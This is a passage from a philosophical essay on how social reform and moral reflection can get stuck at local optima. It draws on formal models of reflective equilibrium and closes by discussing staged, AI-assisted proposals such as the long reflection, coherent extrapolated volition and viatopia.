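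The prospect of revision can change that decision. In one of the earlier break-even cases, the route to the ideal was worth taking only if its chance of success was above 37 percent. Suppose reformers put that chance at 50 percent, but think there is only a 60 percent chance that their target will still deserve its score when they arrive. If an outdated target is no better than a failed attempt, their chance of success falls to 30 percent, and they should choose the local improvement. But a society that is no longer the best could still score 90, which would make the route worthwhile. Reformers therefore need to know how good their destination is likely to be, and whether it is ideal makes little difference.

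This leaves provisional ideals with a smaller but useful role. They can suggest possibilities that nobody has considered, and Barrett would give them a little weight when other considerations are nearly tied. They don't justify large and certain sacrifices.

### Getting better at getting better

Barrett proposes that reformers concerned about the long term should try to make their society more "progressive," by which he means better at improving, whatever it improves into. They would then weigh short-term justice against how quickly and reliably their society will become more just, instead of against progress toward an ideal.

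Suppose one reform would raise a society's score from 50 to 60 and leave it improving by one point per period. Another would raise the score only to 55 but let the society improve by two points per period, perhaps because it included a system for finding out which policies work. The second society would catch up after five periods, and after ten its higher later scores would have offset its lower early ones. People choosing the second reform wouldn't need to know what either society would eventually look like, but they would need some idea of the two rates of improvement.

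It is easier to judge a reform after trying it than to predict how it will turn out, so Barrett wants us to treat solutions as hypotheses. A society learns from them if it monitors the results, keeps records and studies what other societies have done. It should sometimes choose a policy that it expects to be slightly less just if it will learn more from that policy. But radical reforms change so many things at once that it is hard to tell what caused the result, and a small pilot may not work the same way on a national scale. Barrett suggests that modest reforms on a fairly large scale may avoid both problems. He rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not accepted them, or whose burdens systematically fall on disadvantaged groups.

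Barrett also favors policies that are easy to reverse, because learning from a mistake is of limited use to people who can't undo it. An example shows how much reversibility can matter. Suppose a society that scores 60 tries an unfamiliar scheme whose score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| What the society does | Average total over ten periods |
|---|---|
| Keeps its present institutions | 600 |
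| Adopts the scheme permanently | 500 |
| Tries the scheme for one period, then keeps it only if it scores above 60 | 662 |

In the last row, the society averages 50 during the trial. It then has a 60 percent chance of going back to 60 and a 40 percent chance of keeping a scheme that scores 80 on average, so it averages 68 in each of the other nine periods. Being able to go back turns a bad gamble into a good one. The calculation assumes that the society can go back without loss, which is rarely true of real institutions.

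Reversibility can also go too far, since a society that can easily undo failed reforms may also undo successful ones. Barrett therefore wants selection mechanisms, which tend to preserve reforms that work and remove those that don't. He discusses two approaches. In an experimental democracy, citizens vote for a reform, monitor its effects, and then vote on whether to keep it. In a polycentric system, different regions or groups try different rules at the same time, and successful rules attract people and imitators. Gaus favored the second. Barrett considers the difference mainly one of emphasis, since most supporters of each approach accept part of the other.

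A society can experiment and still have ideals. The psychologist Donald Campbell imagined a society that would treat its reforms as experiments. In *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, Campbell (1991) says it would state ideal goals but would not "dogmatically defend" them against disconfirming evidence. He also saw politicians' incentives as an obstacle, because politicians have to oversell a reform to get it passed and then have good reason to prevent anyone from measuring its results.

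Barrett considers the objection that an ideally progressive society should be as hard to identify as an ideally just one. He replies that reformers don't need to identify it. They can look for particular things that keep their society from learning and try to fix them, for example by having a policy evaluated by someone other than the politicians who proposed it.

This reply only partly succeeds. Reformers who say that independent evaluation will help their country improve for generations are making the kind of long-range prediction Barrett distrusts. He answers that better knowledge of how institutions work will generally help reformers whichever goals they later adopt, whereas steps toward one particular ideal may be wasted if that ideal is wrong. He judges his approach better than the alternatives but offers no guarantee. He also leaves open which standard of justice to use in judging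 an experiment, so people with different views of justice may still disagree about which experiments worked.

### When experiments make a society worse

Better knowledge also has to reach people who will use it well. Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, list four ways social experiments can disappoint. The experiments may produce no relevant information, people may not carry out the informative ones, people may not use the results well, and the risks may be unacceptable.

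Injustice can aggravate all four problems. A government that answers only to the rich may not collect data on how its policies affect the poor, and it is unlikely to try a reform that threatens its supporters. If someone else tries one, the government can ignore the results. It may also run its risky experiments in neighborhoods whose residents are too weak to object. Barrett and Buchanan conclude that where injustice is severe, experimentation may make a society worse.

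They also warn that knowledge and flexibility are dangerous when people use them for bad ends. An official who learns which polling stations matter most to turnout can use this to help people vote or to stop them. If laws expire unless the legislature renews them, it is easy to drop a failed policy, but just as easy to drop the protection of an unpopular minority.

Barrett and Buchanan recommend keeping experiments and working on the injustices that make them unreliable. This reduces the conflict between short-term justice and progressiveness, because giving excluded people a vote or a free press can serve both. But because Barrett's approach relies on experiments, it is least dependable in the countries that most need reform. Those countries may have to start with ordinary problem solving.

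### Search rules for a society with one history

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they write programs to find high points on landscapes too large to map. They have developed several rules for escaping a local optimum. We can compare these rules on the earlier landscape of three mental health reforms, where a country scored 50 at the start and 100 with all three.

| Rule | Result in the example |
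|---|---|
| Hill climbing: make the best single change, and stop when none helps | Stops at 60, with only the disability income |
| Long jump: consider several changes at once | Goes from 60 to 100 by closing the hospitals and opening clinics together |
| Random restart: begin again from a randomly chosen point | Hill climbing reaches 100 from six of the eight possible starting points |
| Accept temporary losses: sometimes make a change that lowers the score | Can go from 60 to 50 by closing the hospitals, then to 100 by opening clinics |

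Hill climbing is the only one of these rules that never makes things worse, but it is also the only one that can't get past 60 from the country's actual starting point. The others work well for a computer, but each creates difficulties for a society.

When people understand how the changes fit together, a long jump is a package of reforms like the one discussed earlier. Blind long jumps, made without that understanding, soon become unlikely to bring further improvement. If every jump leads to a society with an independent random score, and a searcher has tried *n* societies and kept the best, the chance that the next one will be better is 1/(*n* + 1). After nine tries it is one in ten, and after 99 it is one in a hundred. Few countries have tried even nine constitutions, whereas a computer program can make a million tries in a few seconds.

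Random restarts are even less available, because a country always starts from where its history has left it and can't begin elsewhere as a stuck program can. In the example, one restart has a 75 percent chance of reaching 100, and two have a 94 percent chance of reaching it at least once, but a country already at 60 can't restart.

Programs that accept losses usually do so at random, and less and less often as the search goes on. In the best-known method, simulated annealing, the chance of accepting a loss is

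*e*^(−loss/*T*)

where *T* is a number that the programmer gradually lowers. When *T* is 10, the program accepts a loss of 10 points about 37 percent of the time. When *T* is 2, it does so less than 1 percent of the time. Early in the search it therefore wanders across valleys, and later it settles on a peak. It can also store the best point it has found and return there at the end.

A society can't justify imposing losses at random in the hope of finding something better, as a search algorithm might, because some losses are permanent. Repealing a failed policy doesn't bring back the people who died under it, and trust in public institutions may take decades to recover. Programmers also judge a search by the point it finally reaches, whereas a society has to count every period, since people live through all of them. It can still accept a temporary loss for a specific reason, such as a year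 of disruption while clinics replace hospitals.

Societies do have one advantage over a single program, which is that they can learn from one another. Ornstein, Hammond and colleagues (2020), in *Rugged landscapes*, studied a similar situation in public health, where organizations often fail to put well-supported programs into practice or to keep them going. They adapted a landscape model from evolutionary biology and compared three approaches:

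- **Plan-Do-Study-Act:** make a change locally, study the result, and act on it. This is a form of hill climbing.
- **Evidence-based interventions:** adopt a program that research has already found effective. This is like a long jump to a place that somebody else has checked.
- **Evidence-based decision-making:** combine evidence from several independent sources with knowledge of local conditions.

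The modeled problems varied in size (*N*), ruggedness (*K*) and dependence on local context (*S*). *Rugged landscapes* reports results for universal problems, where the right answer didn't depend on context, with *N* = 10 and *S* = 0. For these problems, local trials did well on their own when *K* was low. As *K* rose, a mixture of local trials and borrowed interventions did best. But for problems that depended on context, Ornstein and colleagues found that evidence-based decision-making was most effective.

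The result for rugged problems makes sense, because a borrowed program can move an organization off a lesser peak and local trials can then improve on it. A country could similarly adopt another country's pension system and adjust it over several years. But setting *S* to zero assumes that what works in one place works everywhere, which is much less plausible for a whole society than for a vaccination campaign. If context matters, reformers need several independent sources of evidence, but there are only about 200 countries, and they have copied too much from one another for their experiences to be fully independent.

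Countries are still the closest thing reformers have to random restarts, since they started from different places and many have ended up in different places. Transitional complexity limits what reformers can do with this evidence. Reformers in a country that opened its borders first can judge a neighbor with both open borders and generous welfare to be more just, and still lack the votes to follow it.

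## Can moral reflection get stuck at a local optimum?

Reformers judge societies by their own views about justice, and those views may need improving too. We can picture that improvement as a climb on a different landscape. Each point is a set of moral judgments and principles that someone could hold, and its height is how well supported the set is, or how well its parts fit together. A person is at a local optimum if no small revision would improve her view, even though a quite different view would be better.

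Barrett warns against applying conclusions about ideal justice directly to ethics or rationality. Many of the same questions arise there, but ideals may also have other uses. Some moral philosophers tell people to emulate an ideal, such as by doing what a perfectly virtuous person would do. An argument against ideals as distant targets for reform doesn't apply to that advice, which has other problems. For example, a perfect moral code might leave the world without violence, but it doesn't follow that nobody may fight off an attacker.

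The geometry of the landscape model carries over to moral reflection, since any collection of points with neighbors and heights can have several peaks. But the evidence doesn't carry over, because fieldwork on how communities share irrigation water doesn't show how moral beliefs depend on each other. Moral views are also easier to try out and abandon than institutions. Someone can try out an unfamiliar moral view in her head for an afternoon and then go back to her old one, but a country can't do this with a constitution.

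### Coherence and truth

Suppose a nobleman believes that birth fixes everyone's place in life, that serfs owe him obedience, and that their suffering matters less than his. These beliefs fit together well. Then he sees a serf's child die and becomes convinced that her pain mattered as much as his own would. If he is right, his view is now closer to the truth but less coherent. If he accepts only changes that make it more coherent, he may talk himself out of the new conviction.

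Truth and coherence therefore give different heights to the same points. Coherence depends on how someone's beliefs relate to each other, while moral truth, if there is any, depends on something more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method of reflective equilibrium justifies a moral principle by its coherence with the rest of our revised beliefs. Some rival approaches treat certain moral beliefs as fixed. The method relies on the hope that climbing toward coherence usually brings people closer to the truth. That hope is reasonable for someone whose starting judgments are mostly right, since conflicts among them will tend to expose the wrong ones, but it is much less reasonable for the nobleman.

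In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist theories support the same principles, although most philosophers treat their proponents as rivals. He concluded, optimistically, that these theorists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides." On this picture, they disagree because they haven't yet reached the best versions of their theories.

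But theorists can't directly measure how close their views are to the truth. They can tell only whether a revision makes their view more coherent, so each could reach the top of a separate mountain, where no further revision seems to help. The philosopher Susan Wolf, who doubted that the three traditions share a summit, called her reply to Parfit "Hiking the Range." Parfit also revised the theories considerably before they agreed, so his revisions may explain their agreement as much as a shared summit does. To find out whether theorists would converge without such help, we need a more exact account of how they revise their views.

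### A model of reflection

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) provided such an account in a form a computer can run. A topic consists of *n* sentences and their negations, together with arguments that determine which sentences imply which others. The arguments play the role that links between features played in the NK model. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of principles from the same list. Her commitments may contain hidden conflicts, but her theory must be consistent.

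Three measures determine how good her overall view is:

- **Account** is how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (*a*/*n*)², where *a* is a penalty. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the penalty, and each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted adds 0.3.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles. It equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *q* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
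- **Faithfulness** is how far she has kept to her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (*f*/*n*)², where *f* is the number she has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The score of the whole view is a weighted sum:

*Z* = *α*ₐ × account + *α*ₛ × systematicity + *α*𝒇 × faithfulness

The three weights, which add up to 1, matter because the measures often conflict. For example, a theory with a separate principle for every judgment would fit the judgments perfectly but not be systematic.

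The person starts with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that scores highest with them. She then chooses the commitments that score highest with that theory. She alternates between these two steps, breaking ties at random, until neither step changes anything.

Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always ends and never lowers the score. It is a kind of hill climbing, but with far longer steps than a reformer could take, because the person reflecting can replace her whole theory or all her commitments at once, though not both together. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare her to someone looking for the best square on a chessboard who can see only one row or one column at a time.

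### A view that no single revision improves

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the trolley problem:

- **Judge:** A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- **Switch:** A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
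- **Bridge:** A bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five workers.
- **No Killing:** A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

No Killing implies Judge and Bridge but contradicts Switch. In Freivogel's example, someone starts by accepting all three judgments, and weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. She adopts No Killing as her theory, reverses her judgment about Switch, and reaches the highest available score.

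The outcome changes if she revises in a different order. Say she starts with the same three judgments, but her theory consists of Judge alone, and she revises her judgments before her theory. Her theory doesn't imply Switch or Bridge, so the formulas favor dropping both. That leaves Judge as her only judgment and her only principle. The table shows her options from there.

| Judgments | Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
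|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (now) | Judge (now) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Judge | No Killing | 0.949 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.947 |
| Everything No Killing implies | Judge | 0.438 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.684 |
| Everything No Killing implies | No Killing | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

If she changes only her theory, it will imply three things she doesn't believe. If she changes only her judgments, her theory will explain just one of the four. No other change to only one of them would help either, so she stays at 0.975, although changing both together would take her to 0.994.

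Her present view is hard to call a moral outlook, since it covers only one judge. It scores well because a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little it implies. Freivogel and Cacean classify such end points as trivial, and the original model rarely produces them. The example shows how someone can get stuck, but it isn't a typical case.

It also shows that a more coherent view isn't always closer to the truth. To reach the higher score, she has to believe that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Thomson came to think so, but many philosophers disagree. If they are right, the best-scoring view contains a false belief that the stuck view avoids.

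### How often does the model get stuck?

Beisbart and colleagues first tested the model on a topic with seven sentences, two of which were competing principles that each implied four others. They ran it from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and 95 percent of the runs ended at a global optimum. When they instead used four fixed sets of commitments and varied the weights at random, 88 percent did.

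These results are less reassuring than they look, because every run used the same simple set of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean tested 576,000 combinations of commitments, arguments, weights and model versions, on topics with six to nine sentences. With the weights closest to those that produced the 95 percent figure, the original model reached a global optimum only between half and two-thirds of the time.

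They also tested a version in which people can change their attitude to only one sentence at each step. This is closer to how people think, since nobody reviews every possible theory.

| What a person can change in one step | End points that are global optima | Range across weights |
|---|---|---|
| The whole theory, or all commitments | 76% | 31% to 98% |
| One sentence of the theory, or one commitment | 33% | 9% to 92% |

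The weights make such a large difference partly because account is the only measure that connects the theory to the commitments. With no weight on account, a person could choose the best theory and the best commitments separately, and Beisbart and colleagues proved that she would then never get stuck. In the larger study, the original model did worst when account had a weight of 0.8 and best when systematicity had a weight of 0.7. Dependence has a similar effect on institutions, where lesser peaks arise because the best setting of one feature depends on another. But a person who cared only about account would never get stuck either, because she could always make her theory and her commitments match exactly.

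Real moral views are much larger than the ones in these simulations. A person can accept, reject or ignore each sentence, so nine sentences allow 19,683 possible sets of commitments. Freivogel mentions that one detailed attempt to justify a precautionary principle by this method would need more than a hundred sentences, which allow more than 10⁴⁷ sets. People with views of that size have to proceed by small steps. The small-step version did worse as the number of sentences rose from six to nine, and nobody knows whether it would keep getting worse.

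The percentages also don't measure how much people lose by getting stuck. In the trolley example the loss was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems negligible. But the stuck person in that example has no opinion about pushing people off bridges, and someone stuck just below her highest peak might hold very different beliefs from those she would hold at the top.

### Do people with different starting points end up together?

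So far, "global optimum" has meant the best view for a person with particular initial commitments. Because a view's score depends partly on how faithful it is to those commitments, two people who start with different commitments are on different landscapes, even if they use the same arguments and weights. They can each reach the highest point on their own landscape and still disagree. In Gaus's model, by contrast, reformers who share a perspective can agree on the highest point even if they start from different societies.

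Removing faithfulness from the score wouldn't make them agree. Freivogel and Cacean point out that every principle, combined with everything it implies, would then be a global optimum. "Serfs owe obedience" would score as well as "everyone's suffering matters equally." Choosing between the two principles therefore has to depend partly on a person's initial judgments, not on coherence alone.

To measure how much the starting point matters, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and ran the model from two random starting points for each. He counted only full equilibria, which are global optima where the theory implies exactly what the person believes. Of the starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77 percent led to only one. But when both starting points in a pair led to exactly one, the two equilibria were the same in only 27 percent of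 cases.

People tended to move closer together. The share of pairs with compatible commitments, meaning that one person could accept everything both of them believed without contradiction, rose from 7 percent at the beginning to 31 percent at the end. With other weights, the share of pairs that reached the same equilibrium ranged from 15 percent when faithfulness had a weight of 0.44 to 34 percent when systematicity had a weight of 0.55. Freivogel suspects that the demand for systematic theories promotes agreement because it leaves fewer theories to choose from.

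Disagreement has sources other than starting points. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a rival model in which people consider one case at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle covers a central case and every case similar enough to it. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a new case, people can suppress the intuition, change the central case, change how much similarity they require, or come back to the case later.

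Suppose two people describe acts by four yes-or-no features, and both think an act is wrong if it differs in at most one feature from the central case yes-yes-yes-no. They then consider no-yes-yes-yes, which differs in two features, and both feel sure that it is wrong too. One makes yes-yes-yes-yes her new central case, and the other chooses no-yes-yes-no. Both principles now cover the new case, but the two people disagree about six of the 16 possible cases, even though neither made a mistake.

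Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that groups of ten people in their model usually reached several different equilibria, even when the members had a good deal in common. All ten agreed only in very limited circumstances. But unlike real people, people in the model can never change their minds about a case they have already accepted or rejected. This rule guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it probably also increases disagreement by making early choices permanent.

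### Does this discredit reflection?

Peter Singer objected in 1974 that reflective equilibrium could lead different people to different moral theories, and other critics have repeated this since. Richard Brandt complained that the method gives people no way to resolve their disagreements. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath concluded that it is too weak to justify moral beliefs. A thoughtful slaveholder could remove the inconsistencies in his opinions and end up with a more consistent defense of slavery. If his reflection justifies his view as much as an abolitionist's justifies hers, the justification doesn't seem worth much.

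Pluralists such as Catherine Elgin reply that more than one view can be justified. Reflection still rules out many views. When Freivogel ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 sets of arguments, a median of 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different ones. However, for every sentence in every set of arguments, some equilibrium contained the sentence and another contained its negation. Narrowing the range of views therefore won't do much to reassure a critic who worries about slavery if one of the remaining views still defends it.

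Freivogel answers that an equilibrium is always provisional, because people who learn that others have reached a very different conclusion have a new reason to reconsider their own. This is good advice, but the model doesn't include people learning about each other's conclusions, and Freivogel leaves open whether doing so would lead them to agree or polarize. The slaveholder may also have a ready explanation for why abolitionists disagree with him.

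Much of the dispute depends on what reflection is for. If moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinions, two people who reach contradictory conclusions can't both be right. Reaching an equilibrium is then weak evidence of truth unless we have independent reason to trust the judgments we started with. But some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on what she would conclude from her own values after full reflection. They can accept that people with different values reach different conclusions.

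Even on that second view, it is a problem if one person's values can lead her to several conclusions, because her values would then not settle what she ought to do. In Freivogel's simulations, 23 percent of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to more than one, depending on how the model broke ties. A person in this position could perhaps treat the conclusions as equally acceptable, as she might treat two equally good careers, but this is harder to accept when the question is whether she may kill one person to save five.

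Thinking for longer might not help either. A 2013 LessWrong comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, distinguished a temporary state of coherence, which new considerations may upset, from the stable state someone would reach after considering every possible moral argument. If early choices limit later ones, as they do in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, even the stable state might depend on the order in which someone considered the arguments.

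Getting stuck is a different kind of failure from reaching a different summit. If someone showed the alternative to the person who believed only Judge, she could see that it scores higher by her own standards. She can want to avoid getting stuck without settling whether there is moral truth. She can look for such alternatives by starting again from another theory or by going through the same arguments in a different order. If she keeps arriving at the same view, she has some reason to think she isn't stuck, though the nobleman might also keep arriving at his own view.

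## What follows for moral reflection carried out in stages with AI?

The nobleman who keeps arriving at his own view might do better with more time, more information and people who disagree with him. Several philosophers and AI researchers want humanity to have these advantages before it makes irreversible decisions, such as how to settle other star systems. Their proposals mostly work in stages. People or machines improve their views, and the improved versions then decide what to do next.

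None of these proposals uses Gaus's model, so claims about how they might get stuck are mostly inferences from it. But two of the people behind the proposals, Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had similar worries of their own.

### What changes from one stage to the next

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity. *What is existential security?* lists the phases as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of extinction, or of another catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. During the long reflection, people would work out what kind of future would be best. According to passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord hoped they would find the true answer, or at least the one that an ideal process of reflection would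 converge on. If even that proved impossible, they would look for the best way to reconcile the remaining views. He guessed that this reflection would be worth spending centuries or more on.

During the long reflection, people would put off the largest irreversible choices while their moral views change. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the idea with Ord, imagined 10 billion people debating moral questions for 10,000 years. In a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay that proposes an alternative, Ord pictured the reflection taking place before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. People would use narrower tools, such as Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems.

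*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Yudkowsky, gave AI a much larger role. An AI would work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were," and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The AI would use its first procedure for working out such wishes mainly to find out which procedure people would prefer, and could then switch to that one. The AI's procedure can therefore change between stages, while the people whose views develop are the AI's predictions of what actual people would become.

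MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, viatopia. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future." Institutions would change first, and they would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win. He thinks superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long in calendar time.

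Two recent works suggest how AI systems might carry values from one stage to the next. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI and institutions together, with AI agents that help people distinguish passing wants from values they would endorse on reflection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI won't help it trample on other countries. AI systems already help develop their successors, so one generation could refuse to help build the next unless the new system included the same guarantee. This is an unusually clear rule for moving from one stage to the next, although it wasn't proposed for moral reflection.

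| Proposal | What changes | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | People's moral views | Humanity's safety and its largest options |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI's procedure for working out what people would want | Its starting point in the wishes of people now alive |
| Viatopia | Institutions, and then people's views | Society's ability to steer toward many futures |
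| Guarantees between AI generations | The AI systems | The guarantee |

The stages may be less distinct than the proposals suggest. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Long reflection* mentions the objection that it may not make sense to divide humanity's strategy into two stages with one taking precedence. Ord partly agrees, calling it a simplification to say that people should remove every trap before they start to reflect.

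### When may the process move on?

The simplest rule is that people at each stage must judge the next one better than their own. This is appealing because nobody would have to accept a change they consider wrong. But it is a form of hill climbing, so people stop when every available revision looks worse to them, even if they would prefer a quite different view once they understood it.

MacAskill himself describes Popper's piecemeal reform as a hill-climbing algorithm in a footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of his essay.

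If the process can move to a stage that looks worse, the move needs a justification. The obvious one is a belief about where the move will lead, but Gaus thought people were bad at forming such beliefs about distant societies. MacAskill hopes to avoid this difficulty by aiming at a waystation, which he calls viatopia, much as lost hikers can head for higher ground without knowing their destination. But he defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of being guaranteed a best feasible outcome, and estimating that value again requires beliefs about where the society will lead.

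Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and any other outcome is worth 10. A comfortable society with a 30 percent chance of the best outcome has an expected value of 37, which is too low for a viatopia, while a harsher society with a 60 percent chance has an expected value of 64 and qualifies. People in the comfortable society could therefore have a reason to make their lives worse, but only if they could tell a 30 percent chance from a 60 percent chance. MacAskill's definition uses the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, which everyone else has to guess.

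In practice, he suggests pursuing things that help with almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. This resembles Barrett's advice to make society better at improving, and it is easier to follow than the definition. But some of the things he lists are less neutral than others. For example, someone certain that her religion is true may see no benefit in keeping every other future open.

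Yudkowsky first suggested that his AI should need much more consensus to bring something about than to prevent it. Later in the same essay, he decided against building this rule into the first version without qualification, because people might then rarely agree enough to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better. In the landscape model's terms, he worried that they would get stuck at a local optimum.

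He also considered letting someone check the result before the AI acted on it. This "Last Judge" would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he asked whether people in the past should be able to veto the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, many would have rejected it, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who relied on present standards could block real moral progress, but would be a poor safeguard against a mistake without them.

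The rule for successive AI systems has the opposite weakness. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have only about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 generations. A mechanism that never failed would preserve bad principles as well as good ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that behavior lasting across generations would presumably be even harder to produce than reliable behavior in one, and that a technique for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in poorly chosen or malicious principles.

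### Three stages of a nobleman's reflection

The nobleman can show how much depends on the rule. Suppose he could hold three views, and can move only between neighboring ones:

- **Birth:** Birth decides who rules, and serfs' suffering counts for less.
- **Equal suffering:** Birth decides who rules, but everyone's suffering counts the same.
- **No born rulers:** Nobody has a right to rule by birth.

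His standards change when his view does, so each view needs three scores. All of them are invented.

| Standards he uses | Birth | Equal suffering | No born rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of Birth | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Those of Equal suffering | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| Those of No born rulers | 5 | 30 | 90 |

He starts with Birth. Where he finishes depends on the rule he follows.

| Rule for moving on | Where he finishes |
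|---|---|
| The next view must look better by his present standards | Birth |
| The next view may look up to 10 points worse | No born rulers |
| The next view must look better by its own standards | No born rulers |
| It must look better by his present standards, and new evidence raises his score for Equal suffering from 60 to 75 | No born rulers |
| The same, but his original standards keep a veto | Equal suffering |

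In Gaus's model, a reformer who takes only upward steps can't finish lower than she started, because she keeps the same scores throughout. The nobleman can finish lower by his original scores, because his scores change along the way. In the fourth row, he approves of each step when he takes it and ends up with a view he originally scored at 10.

Most readers will be glad that he does, but the numbers don't show that he has improved. If we swapped the first and last labels, the table would describe someone who began by rejecting hereditary rule and came to defend serfdom in two steps, each of which seemed reasonable at the time.

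The third rule, which relies on hindsight, is especially weak because people who have adopted a view will usually prefer it to the one they left. Yudkowsky's AI would rely partly on hindsight, since it would consider what our later selves would regret. He considered limiting this with a measure he called distance, which is how hard it would be to explain a later self's wishes to the present self. The AI would need much stronger grounds to do something that present people couldn't understand than to stop something.

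Under the second rule, the nobleman needs a reason to accept a loss of 10 points. He might have one that doesn't depend on knowing where he will finish. Perhaps he has often changed his mind after learning how other people live, and his new opinions have survived later evidence. That record would give him a reason to trust this kind of change, but it supports short steps better than long ones.

### Could AI predict unfamiliar societies?

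AI would help most directly if it could extend the neighborhood, the set of societies that people can judge with some confidence. In an earlier example, a reformer who was 90 percent likely to be right about each feature of a new society had only a 4 percent chance of being right about all thirty. An AI that was 99 percent likely to be right about each would have a 74 percent chance. With a hundred features it would still have a 37 percent chance, so a modest gain in accuracy could extend the neighborhood to much more distant societies.

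It would be hard to know whether an AI had become this accurate. We can test forecasters on questions whose answers we will soon learn, such as who will win an election. A high score is good evidence of skill on similar questions, but much weaker evidence of skill at predicting how an untried economy would work. Long-range predictions are also a problem, since Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. An AI might predict accurately much further ahead, but if we tested it only on new predictions, we would need twenty years to confirm that it could do so over twenty years.

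AI makes a faster test possible. Researchers could train a model only on text written before, say, 1950 and ask it to predict how institutions introduced in the 1960s would work. People can't take this test because they can't forget what happened. If the model predicted well, that would be the kind of evidence Gaus's argument assumes we lack, although only about societies that someone eventually built.

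Development in stages also allows some learning by trial and error. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that if AI advances less abruptly, people can learn from one generation of systems how to align the next. He mentioned an estimate by Tom Davidson and colleagues that automating AI research might compress about five years of progress into one. That is fast, but slower than the leaps over days or weeks that some people once expected. In the landscape model, smaller leaps keep the next system closer to the neighborhood.

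Even with a perfect prediction of a society, people would still have to decide how good that society was. *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* proposes that people reason about morality best within narrow areas close to their regular experience, and that their morals "fail massively" outside them. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares judging very unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data. AI might help a little here too, by describing daily life in such a society vividly enough to make it more familiar. But whoever chose which lives to describe would have a lot of influence over how people judged the society.

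### Would AI advisers differ enough?

A group of people with different perspectives can get stuck in fewer places than its members would individually, as Hong and Page's searchers did. AI could supply different perspectives quickly and easily, by arguing as a Confucian, a libertarian and a utilitarian in turn. But even a large number of these perspectives would be of little use if they all overlooked the same things.

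Suppose each AI adviser has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in an argument. If their mistakes are independent, three advisers will all miss it less than 3 percent of the time. Now suppose that similar training makes all of them miss it together 20 percent of the time, and that the rest of their mistakes are independent. Three advisers will then all miss it about 20 percent of the time, and adding more advisers with the same training can't reduce that below 20 percent.

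*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) provides some evidence of a shared tendency. It compared language models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning, measuring ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Its examples include GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama2-13B-Chat. On average, reasoning raised the score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. The study concludes that reasoning shifts models toward conservation and self-enhancement, although the direction also depended on whether a model had undergone alignment training.

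These shifts are small, and some of the models are old. The label "self-enhancement" also fits loosely, since power is one of the main values Schwartz put under it. A shared shift doesn't necessarily make models more alike, because they could all move the same distance and stay as far apart as before. But pooling their conclusions wouldn't cancel the shift. If newer models also shift, an AI that reasons longer about values doesn't simply see its original values more clearly.

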